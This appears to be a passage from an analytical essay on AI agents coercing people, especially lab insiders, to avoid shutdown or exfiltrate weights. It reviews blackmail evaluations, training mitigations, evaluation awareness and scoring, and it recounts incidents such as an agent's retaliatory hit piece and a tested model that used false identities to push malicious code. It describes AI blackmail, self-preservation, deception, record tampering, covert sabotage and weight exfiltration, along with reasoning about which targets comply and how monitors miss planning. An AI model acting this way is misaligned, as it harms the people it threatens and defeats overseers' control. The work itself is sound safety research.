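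Shavell and Spier reach a related result for threateners who would benefit from exposing the victim, for instance by selling the story to a newspaper. If the game has a fixed last round, the victim pays nothing and the threatener reveals the secret. In the last round, the threatener would sell the story whether or not the victim had paid, so the victim would not pay. With no later payment to wait for, the threatener would also sell in the round before, so the victim would not pay then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the game has no fixed end, the victim may keep paying indefinitely, because the threatener stays quiet to get the next payment.

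Whether an AI has reason to protect the person it threatens depends largely on what it wants from her. If it needs more running time every month, it has a continuing reason to protect the person who supplies it. If it wants a single copy of its weights, that reason largely disappears once the transfer is complete, though her knowledge of the transfer might still restrain it. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence but can't make the promise binding. If the prisoner has done something disgraceful, confessing it to the kidnapper may solve the problem, because each can then ruin the other. An administrator who approved the transfer would have a similar bond with the AI, but she would lose her hold over it once the lab noticed the transfer.

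Copying makes the promise even harder to trust. In Ginsburg and Shechtman's standard example, the blackmailer has photographed a temperance campaigner drinking whiskey and offers to sell him the negative, which he could then burn. Old messages in a mail system have no single original to destroy, and an AI can't easily prove that it has deleted every file it made from them. Other copies of the model, or anyone who stole the files, might also have them and not feel bound by one copy's promise. If the developer retrains the model, its successor may not be disposed to keep the promise either. These risks raise *r* and give a well-informed target less reason to comply.

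The law lets a photographer give an embarrassing picture to a newspaper but forbids him to demand money from the subject for keeping it private, which legal scholars call a paradox. *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality* (Shavell, 1993) defends the ban because it lets people live and speak freely without fear of having to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing facts private. A human blackmailer risks prison by making the demand. Nobody can imprison an AI, so its operators have to deter it by threatening to withdraw its permissions or shut it down, which works only if the AI takes such consequences into account.

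Schelling's most useful idea for defenders is that a person who can't comply, or can't prove that they did, is hard to coerce. He explains the secret ballot this way. Voters can't show anyone how they voted, so any punishment would be unrelated to their votes. In the formula, *q* equals *r* and the left side is zero. The same would hold if an AI pressed an official to vote for keeping a model in service, as long as the committee's ballot was secret and the AI had no other way to learn how each member voted. Schelling also mentions trucks with signs saying the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock, and watchmen whose employer assigns them in random pairs. The sign has to be visible before anyone makes a threat, because a blackmailer who learns too late that the target can't deliver may already have done the damage.

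### Threatening many people

An agent that can read a whole company's mail might threaten more than one person. Suppose it threatens ten, each of whom independently has a 2% chance of complying and a 40% chance of reporting the threat. The chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%, and the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. If nobody does both, the chance that somebody complies and nobody reports is 0.17%.

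Even a near-certain report helps the lab only if it arrives in time. The lab can withdraw running time and exemptions from monitoring the next morning, but a report then is too late if the weights were transferred overnight. A delay between approval and transfer would give the other nine people time to report.

The calculation also assumes that people choose independently, which is unlikely among colleagues. Suppose instead that half of workplaces are trusting and half are fearful. In the trusting ones, 70% of threatened people report and none comply. In the fearful ones, only 10% report and 4% comply. The averages are still 40% reporting and 2% complying. But the chance that none of ten targets in the same workplace reports rises from 0.6% to about 17%, almost entirely because of the fearful workplaces. The chance that somebody complies and nobody reports rises from 0.17% to about 6.4%.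 A lab that relies on an industry's average reporting rate could therefore badly underestimate its own risk.

People also react to what happens to others. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, notes that a simple two-player model leaves out signals to onlookers, which can matter in practice. If the agent exposes one person who refused, the others will raise their estimates of *q*. If one person reports the threat and the lab shuts the agent down, the others will lower their estimates, and some who had been keeping quiet may come forward.

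Something like this happened in a dispute over English car prices that Ginsburg and Shechtman recount. The Motor Trade Association kept a "Stop List" of dealers who undercut its fixed prices, and its members refused to supply anyone on the list. In 1926 one of its officials told a garage owner named Read that he could pay £250 instead of being listed. Read took the letter to the police, and a jury convicted the official of blackmail. The conviction gave another firm, Hardie and Lane, a reason to sue for the return of £100 it had paid toward a similar levy. The firm won at trial but lost on appeal, and the House of Lords later held that a trade association could lawfully make such demands to protect its business interests. Read's position was easier than the administrator's, since he had no shameful secret to reveal by reporting.

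Catching one human blackmailer reveals little about what other people will do, but reporting a threat from an AI could help expose other threats, because copies of the same model share the same weights and may behave alike in similar circumstances. If the company that received the threat told every other organization using that model, each would have a reason to search its own logs.

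## Do AI models choose blackmail when it serves their goals?

Many models choose blackmail in one widely used test, but recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never do. The test puts a model in the situation where an AI would have most reason to threaten someone, with a deadline, a damaging fact and no gentler way to get what it wants. The results show that some models will make the threat in that situation, but low blackmail rates are harder to interpret because newer models can often tell that they are being tested.

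### The blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic described a blackmail test in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. The researchers asked the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to emails. These implied that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared Claude's values and was more capable.

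Anthropic designed the scenario so that Claude Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. It also made little effort to hide what it was doing.

In June 2025 Anthropic followed this with a fuller version. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes how Claude found out that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude wrote to him that "all relevant parties" would receive details of the affair if he went ahead, and that the information would stay confidential if he canceled the shutdown. The message had a demand, a deadline and the kind of assurance that Schelling thought a threat needs. Anthropic then tried similar setups on 16 models from several developers, and most showed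 some propensity to blackmail. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options there too.

Blackmail rates depend heavily on the details of the scenario. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) used a simplified version in which the model read the emails and responded once, instead of acting over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro coerced someone in 41.5% of 200 runs, Grok-4 in 5.5% and GPT-4o in none. Claude Opus 4 did so in 2%, compared with 84% in Anthropic's original test. Hryszko suggests that developers may have trained their models against the scenario in the meantime, but this seems unlikely for Claude Opus 4 because developers don't normally retrain a version they have already released. The simpler setup probably explains more of the gap.

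### Why the models did it

One explanation is instrumental convergence, since a model can't pursue its goal after its operators have wiped it. The reasoning models write before acting often fits this explanation. In a sample from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the model writes that decommissioning would end its ability to serve American interests, the goal in its instructions. It acknowledges that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but concludes that its goal comes first.

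However, the reasons a model writes down may not drive its decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 20 chains of reasoning from each of four models, all of which had led to blackmail. They removed one sentence at a time, let the model continue from that point 100 times, and checked how often it still chose blackmail. Models often repeat a deleted idea, so the researchers also counted how many deletions it took to keep the idea out.

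Statements about self-preservation, such as one that the model's survival outweighs other ethical considerations, were the easiest to remove, and removing them made almost no difference to the outcome. Sentences in which the model worked out a plan mattered more. Macar and colleagues conclude that talk of survival is closer to a rationalization than a cause. But the email about the replacement was still in the prompt, so the prospect of replacement could have influenced the models even when they didn't mention it. The experiment does show that a monitoring system that looks only for talk of survival could miss the planning, which has more effect on the outcome.

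Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that the blackmail came mainly from a gap in the company's safety training, rather than from training that accidentally encouraged it. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats, while the blackmail test has the model act on its own with software tools. On their account, a model without relevant safety training falls back on the text it was first trained on, which includes a lot of science fiction about hostile AI, and continues the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story. One piece of evidence is that in a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name.

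A few sentences about working relationships can also change how often a model coerces people. Hryszko told the models that they had worked with the team for 18 months and that their colleagues valued their judgment, which cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of coercion from 41.5% to 19%. When Hryszko instead told it that colleagues doubted it and that a performance review was coming, the rate was 37.5%, not significantly different from the original. The other three models coerced people too rarely to show a clear effect. Hryszko argues that training rewards models both for pleasing users and for suspecting them, and that they turn to coercion when pleasing fails. The story explanation fits the result about as well, because a trusted colleague is a different character from an AI that nobody wants to keep.

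### Training models not to blackmail

The obvious remedy, training a model on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave, reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15% in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios like the ones in their tests, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not misbehave. The rates are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

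They then kept the same kind of scenario and improved the answers. While generating the transcripts, they added an instruction that encouraged the AI to discuss its values and to leave decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on only the situation and the more thoughtful response. This cut misbehavior to about 3%, and to about 1% when they used nearly three times as much text. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, but it explained why more often in the improved set.

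In a third set of examples, the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and asked the AI for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) worked as well as training on the much larger sets that imitated the tests. The results depended on a last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of runs, compared with 22% before any of this training.

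If models blackmail because they are continuing a familiar story, training them on different stories should make blackmail less common. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fiction in which AI systems behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. These figures come from a different setup and can't be compared directly with the averages over three tests. In separate experiments, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through further training that rewarded harmless behavior.

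They warn that training a model on situations that closely resemble the test can remove the symptom, and with it the evidence of a wider problem. Anthropic has released only two models trained this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations very unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained this way. Graves cites the near-zero rate and warns intelligence agencies not to take too much comfort from it. The way Anthropic achieved that rate is a good reason for her caution.

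Later training that rewards one kind of misbehavior can also make a model somewhat more likely to misbehave in quite different situations. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution. They then rewarded it for breaking the rules, in one experiment by answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems and in another by cheating on coding tasks. Training on the harmful requests made every version of the model take harmful actions more often on Anthropic's misalignment test, while training on the coding tasks led to only a slight increase.

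Before any rewards for misbehavior, the constitution hadn't helped much on that test. Two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference, which seems to contradict Kutasov and colleagues. But the reason given was loyalty to the United States, a strange basis for a rule against harm, and the experiment covered one small model with one training run per constitution. The experiment is better evidence that bad rewards can erode good behavior than that ethical explanations don't work.

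### Results for newer models

Blackmail rates now vary widely between developers' models. In an informal replication in 2026, independent researchers ran 22 models from nine developers through the blackmail scenario, 100 times under each set of instructions. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 blackmailed in 0 to 1% of runs, even when told that nobody would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. Adding instructions not to jeopardize human safety cut the rate from 95% to 10% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 91% to 9% for the older GPT-4.1, but only to 64% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For some models, the blackmail rate therefore depends largely on whether the customer includes such an instruction.

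A model that scores zero in 100 runs may still blackmail occasionally. A model that blackmails 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without doing so, and one that blackmails once in a thousand runs would have about a 90% chance. A low blackmail score also doesn't guarantee good behavior in other scenarios. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, never blackmailed anyone in the standard condition but leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs of another scenario. The replication used a well-known scenario with few changes, so models could have learned about it from their training data.

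*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes another attempt to repeat the tests. In a corporate espionage scenario, every model clearly refused. In the blackmail scenario, most replies that weren't clear refusals hit the length limit partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper concludes that properly testing whether its own method reduces misbehavior would require harder, less widely known scenarios.

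A 2026 follow-up from Anthropic notes the company's substantial progress on the blackmail tests but also reports other concerning behavior in simulated workplaces. Agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. These failures are less dramatic than blackmail, but they could weaken oversight without anyone feeling threatened.

### Did the researchers force the result?

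*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe delighted researchers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but the researchers didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

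Summerfield and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, worry that AI researchers are making similar mistakes. The blackmail scenario puts the model under strong pressure and rules out other ways to reach its goal. The results show that the model can produce blackmail, but they reveal little about how often it would do so in a less contrived situation. Summerfield and colleagues also ask for better control conditions. For example, a model that must recommend one dessert but has learned that another is better might switch between the two, and nobody would consider that a danger to humanity. A model with conflicting instructions about its own shutdown might be switching between them in the same way.

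Anthropic wrote that extreme actions by the final Claude Opus 4 were rare and hard to elicit, and that they didn't seem to reflect a tendency in ordinary contexts. But someone defending a lab also needs to know what a model does in the rare bad case. Suppose one agent session in ten million leaves a model with a secret it could use for blackmail, a deadline and no decent option. A billion sessions would include about 100 such cases. A model that blackmails in 84% of them would make about 84 threats, and one that does so in 1% would make about one. The session figures are invented, but they show why a score from an artificial scenario can matter even if the situation is very rare. A test that also offered easier options would mostly measure how often the model chose those.

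Later experiments added some of the missing controls. In the 22-model replication, DeepSeek Chat blackmailed in 72% of standard runs and in 24% of runs where it faced replacement but had no conflict over goals. The small models in the researchers' earlier work blackmailed in 0 to 1% of runs without that conflict. Hryszko cites a 2025 study by Gomez in which giving models an independently run channel for raising concerns cut blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21% across ten models. That supports the objection, since most of the blackmail disappeared once the models had another option. But Gomez also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 sometimes used sensitive information coercively with no conflict over goals and no immediate threat to them, which a lack of alternatives can't fully explain.

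### Role-play

Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing these models as if they had settled intentions. They compare a language model, which can play many characters, to an actor who convincingly plays a gangster. The audience learns little from the performance about what the actor wants or would do off stage. Kutasov and colleagues largely accept a version of this argument when they suggest that Claude was continuing a dramatic story.

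Even if a model sends a threat only because it is playing a role, the insider who receives it is still being threatened, and real circumstances could lead the model to play the same role. A company would recreate the scenario by accident if it planned to replace an agent and left evidence of an affair in emails the agent can read. Graves makes a similar point about intelligence agencies, arguing that if fiction can shape what a model does when it faces shutdown, other stories in its training data might distort its analysis.

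The role-play objection weakens the case for a sustained campaign much more than the case for a single threat. Sending one message takes little persistence, but getting weights out of a lab and running them somewhere else could take weeks. A model that briefly plays a villain may not keep up the role for that long. In 2025, Anthropic found no coherent hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 and judged it poor at pursuing misaligned aims on its own.

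### Do the models know it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures it by counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted and by asking the model to tell test transcripts from real ones. Summerfield and colleagues caution that a model that can tell such transcripts apart does not necessarily know when it is being tested itself.

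In 2025, an automated check of 414 audit transcripts found only five possible signs that Claude Opus 4 knew it was being tested, and 18 for Claude Sonnet 4. Results from newer models are much harder to interpret. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, omits the full blackmail results because the model so often said it was in a test. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognized tests without saying so, and did not trust its behavior in them to show what it would do in a real emergency.

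Models may recognize tests more often than they say so. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use even when it doesn't mention this. Graves describes a technique that partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Its results suggested that Opus 4.6 and another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, believed they were in a test more often than they said so. thezvi predicted that later Opus models would get better at recognizing tests and mention it less. Claude Opus 4.8 instead mentioned it more. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that Anthropic responded by trying the model inside the company and in test environments that Anthropic believed the model could not tell from real work, and the results looked good.

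Researchers disagree about how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of a test also changed its behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

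The evidence on blackmail is also mixed. Hryszko recounts that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed significantly more often when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning, which suggests that tests can underestimate the danger. But Gemini 2.5 Pro coerced people less after reading Hryszko's message about trust, which included a sentence saying that the model was not in a test. The message also had several sentences about valued colleagues, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the sentence about testing.

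In the 22-model replication, GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 71% of runs when its instructions mentioned a compliance review and in 95% when they said nobody would see its actions. It may have been avoiding detection, or it may have read the mention of compliance as a hint to behave well. The newest Claude and GPT models stayed at or near zero in both conditions, but a model that suspects a test has no reason to believe that nobody is watching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused in every run. It sometimes said that the situation looked like a test and explained why blackmail would be wrong, and either thought could have led it to refuse.

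This makes high blackmail rates more trustworthy than low ones. A model that blackmails in 99% of runs will make the threat in that scenario whatever it thinks is happening, but a model that never does may be safe or may behave well only in tests. Kutasov and colleagues' results are some evidence of real improvement, because the experimental models they trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. Their base models also finished initial training before Anthropic published the scenario, so those models can't have read about it.

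Models released later may have been trained on accounts of the blackmail research, which could make similar tests of them less reliable. Claude Opus 4 had a problem of this kind. Its training data included about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier experiment on AI deception, and as a result an early version sometimes referred to an invented chicken company from that experiment as if it were real. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rely on related tests for that model.

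### Mistakes in scoring

Researchers usually have another language model read thousands of replies and decide which ones contain blackmail. In the 22-model replication, GPT-4o did this, and its two scoring methods sometimes disagreed. Some replies are hard even for people to classify. One model posed as an employee and wrote to Kyle, mentioning his wife by name and alluding to the affair without stating a threat. The judge model reasonably counted that as blackmail, but a vaguer message could have passed as concern.

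The judge's mistakes matter little when the differences between models are large. If it missed one threat in ten, a model that blackmailed in 95% of runs would still score about 86%, which is alarming. Scores near zero are less reliable. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a hundred, a model that never blackmailed would score 1%, the same as GPT-5.4. Hryszko had a second run of the judging model, Claude Sonnet 4, check every reply that the first had marked as coercive. This removes false alarms but can't recover threats that the first run missed. Missed threats may become the bigger problem as models get better at hinting at threats instead of stating them.

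### What the tests leave out

In the blackmail test, the model mostly tries to stay in service. Getting Kyle to cancel the wipe would weaken oversight, but it wouldn't give the model a copy of its weights or any extra compute. Anthropic tested weight copying in separate scenarios where no insider stood in the way. In a few runs, Claude Opus 4 sent its weights to an outside server after finding evidence that its developers were about to retrain it for a Russian mercenary group. It was much more willing to continue an escape it believed it had already begun than to start one. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to its instructions, which came from an earlier instance of the model. If a coerced insider copied the weights and someone ran them elsewhere, the model would be in much the same position, so its reluctance to start an escape might not help.

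Researchers also wrote the scenario's mailbox to include the leverage the model needs, so it doesn't have to search through years of routine correspondence or work out which facts a person would want to hide.

The researchers score only the threat, and Kyle never decides whether to obey it, so the tests measure a model's willingness to blackmail, not whether the blackmail would work. They don't show whether he would believe the message, give in or call security, or whether the model would expose him if he refused or demand more if he complied. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a greater danger. Suppose one model makes a clumsy threat in 95% of runs and 1% of its targets give in, while another makes a convincing threat in only 5% of runs and 40% of its targets give in. The second model would succeed about twice as often.

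## Can current systems find leverage, and have they pressed real people?

Current AI systems can find damaging facts in other people's files, and at least one has pressed a real person to approve malicious code. But as of early October 2026, no public report has confirmed that an AI coerced anyone who works at an AI lab.

### Finding something damaging

The blackmail test is a poor guide to how well models find leverage, because the researchers planted evidence of the affair in the mailbox. A criminal case that Anthropic described in its August 2025 threat intelligence report is better evidence. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal let Claude decide which data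 to take, work out from stolen financial records how much to demand, and write the ransom notes.

A model that can do this has most of the skills the agent in the invented case would need. But a person chose to commit the crime, and the leverage was over organizations. A hospital obviously wouldn't want its patients' records published, but the threats that would frighten a particular administrator depend on who she is and who she fears will find out.

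Information about individuals is also getting easier to connect. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested whether language models can link anonymous accounts to their owners or to the owners' other accounts. On data with known answers, their best method found up to 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that accuracy.

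An employee who has written anonymously about debts, an illness or a grudge against her employer therefore has less protection than she may think. But identifying an account's owner doesn't by itself give a blackmailer leverage, because most anonymous accounts contain nothing damaging enough to use as a threat. One wrong match in ten is also a high error rate for a blackmailer, because someone who receives a threat about another person's secret has little to fear and a good reason to report it.

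Models can also notice wrongdoing in office files without being asked to look for it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 work on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company. Marcus asked it to tell investors that $180,000 was left to share out. In one run, the model sent the notices, then found a draft showing that Marcus had subtracted a $35,000 "consulting fee" paid to his own account. It reported this to the lawyer handling the closure and later warned investors, although Marcus had told it to stop.

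GPT-5.5 demanded nothing from Marcus, so this was disclosure and not blackmail. But an agent that recognizes such a payment as damaging has found what a blackmailer would need. In another run, GPT-5.5 deleted the record of the payment when Marcus asked, and in a third it refused to send the notice. The researchers had planted the evidence and were looking for striking failures, so the runs don't show how often a model would find a real secret.

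Another of their simulations suggests that a model that disagrees with its colleagues may not try to pressure them. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent in a fictional lab project that it had already objected to twice. After reading the team's messages, it reasoned that the team would restart the experiment if it canceled it openly. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly altered the experiment instead. In 12 of the 20, it also wrote that the situation might be a test, so its behavior in a real lab could differ. Gemini could change the work without anyone's approval, so its choice fits the argument that an AI would turn to threats only after easier methods had failed.

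### Persuading a stranger

An agent that has found a secret still has to get someone to act on its message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study comparing AI with expert persuaders, covering four experiments and 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

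The AI systems beat every group of people. The top performers in most groups could win up to £1,000, and the debaters included four world champions.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
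| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Another 8 hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children.

The AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Writing more would hardly help a blackmailer. The fictional agent can threaten the administrator in two sentences, and another 200 words of facts wouldn't make the old messages more damaging.

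The people in the study also risked almost nothing. Changing their minds about a policy would not endanger their careers, and most people approve of giving to a children's charity. But an administrator who releases model weights could lose her job and face prosecution. The study measured persuasion when the penalty *L* and the moral cost *m* in the compliance formula were close to zero.

The AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). An employee under threat usually knows much more than the AI does about her secret, her manager and her family. She can also leave the conversation and ask someone for help, which people taking a paid survey have little reason to do.

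The study is more relevant to the parts of a threat that depend on belief. A persuasive agent might convince the administrator that it will keep quiet if she complies. If that lowered her estimate of *r*, the chance of exposure after complying, from 0.3 to 0.1, complying would save her 50 instead of 30. That is well above the 25 she would lose by complying in the original example, but still below the 55 she would lose if the lab had better detection. Nobody has measured whether models can change such estimates in a frightened person, and an experiment that seriously threatened real employees would be unethical.

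Expert opinion is too divided to settle the question. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to rank five scenarios in which an AI persuades staff to weaken control over AI. In one, the AI gets a lead security engineer to help take the weights out of the lab. Almost every scenario came first on one researcher's list and last on another's. Those who found the scenarios less realistic tended to doubt that an AI could evade monitoring or keep up a plan over a long period. Levy and colleagues also point out that a failed attempt at persuasion can make the target more suspicious. A threat is probably even more likely to do so, because it reveals the AI's hostility whether or not it works.

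### Pressure, retaliation and blackmail

Three cases from 2026 involve agents and real people, and news coverage of such cases has sometimes failed to distinguish pressure, retaliation and blackmail. Pressure means pushing someone to act without threatening harm if they refuse. Retaliation means harming someone because they have already refused, whereas a target of blackmail can still avoid the harm by complying. Retaliation becomes coercion only if it also carries a threat of further harm.

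### The matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It then replied to the rejection with a link to the post (Willison, 2026).

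The agent's post about Shambaugh is better described as retaliation, with an implied demand that he reconsider, than as coercion. The agent published it after he had refused the code, and he doesn't report any offer to remove it if he changed his mind. It could still intimidate the next maintainer who thinks of turning the agent down. Shambaugh's series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. Lynch and colleagues go further and say that the agent meant to coerce him.

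Shambaugh did not give in. He and the other maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on particular machines to be worth adding anyway. The agent posted an apology but left the attack online.

The case was public from the start, and it shows that an agent can damage someone's reputation without finding a secret. Shambaugh says that the post contained obvious factual errors, yet his impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. *Ars Technica* then ran an article about the incident that attributed fabricated, AI-generated quotations to him, and later retracted it. A blackmailer could use invented accusations in the same way, but the target could deny them and would have less to hide from an employer.

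Shambaugh was also unusually hard to intimidate. He knew the author was an AI, not an obsessive who might come to his house. He had already removed his details from the websites of companies that sell personal information, and he had time to publish a reply the same day. He wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready."

It remains uncertain whether the agent acted alone. Its activity data show that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could have sent it an instruction at any point. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator said they had supervised the agent mostly through short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me".

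The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but it didn't mention attacking anyone. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. His estimates are careful, but they come from the victim alone. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) still calls the event alleged and notes that neither the operator nor the underlying model has been identified.

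Whether a person ordered the attack or the agent acted alone matters a good deal for this threat model, because an attack that a person ordered would be ordinary harassment with a new tool. Shambaugh, who had to deal with the post either way, thinks the distinction matters less than people assume. If the agent did act alone, it was trying to get a project to accept its code, and a maintainer stood in the way. It had no plan to escape or avoid shutdown.

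### False identities in a British government test

The best-documented case of an AI pressing a real person happened in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve hacking challenges in simulated networks. It had given them access to the real internet and switched off developers' cyber-misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

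In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities. According to Levy and colleagues, it used one identity to submit the code with a harmless-sounding explanation and another to endorse it, and sent emails pressing a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 gave false reassurances. It also edited its earlier activity to look innocent.

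The agent demanded approval, much like what was demanded of the administrator in the invented case. It needed a decision from someone with authority over the project, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face that month hacked their way in. Neither account mentions a threat to expose or harm the maintainer, so this was deception and pressure, not coercion. The agent had looked into the maintainers, but there is no sign that it found anything damaging or tried to use it.

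The maintainer refused. A member of the public, who was also suspicious of the code, opened it in an isolated environment built for examining such files. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several of the attempts had come close to succeeding and failed only because people were alert.

AISI discovered the incident itself on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behavior had begun on July 25. The monitoring was general-purpose, and nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened. A three-day delay in detection would be far too long if an agent were pressing someone to approve a transfer of model weights.

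The incident is partial evidence against the claim that models misbehave only when researchers leave them no other choice. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it had to go beyond the rules to solve the challenge. But in some runs it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended, and it still went beyond the rules. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI hadn't prohibited deception either, because it had assumed that models trained to behave well wouldn't need such an instruction.

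AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought that everything was part of the test. The answer would affect any prediction about ordinary use. The 10 runs are also a poor basis for estimating how often agents act this way, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

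Other models may behave similarly. Levy and colleagues report that AISI has since built a test of this behavior with a simulated internet, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive people. In all of these tests the agent was trying to finish a task. Getting a person to help it avoid retirement would be a different goal, but the same skills would be useful.

### The investor's story

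Only one of the three cases takes the form of blackmail, and it is an unverified anecdote from someone with a commercial interest. In January 2026, Barmak Meftah, a partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures, told a TechCrunch podcast about an employee who had tried to stop a company's AI agent from doing something. According to Inc. Russia's retelling, the agent searched the employee's mailbox, found compromising emails and threatened to send them to the board of directors in order to remove an obstacle to its task.

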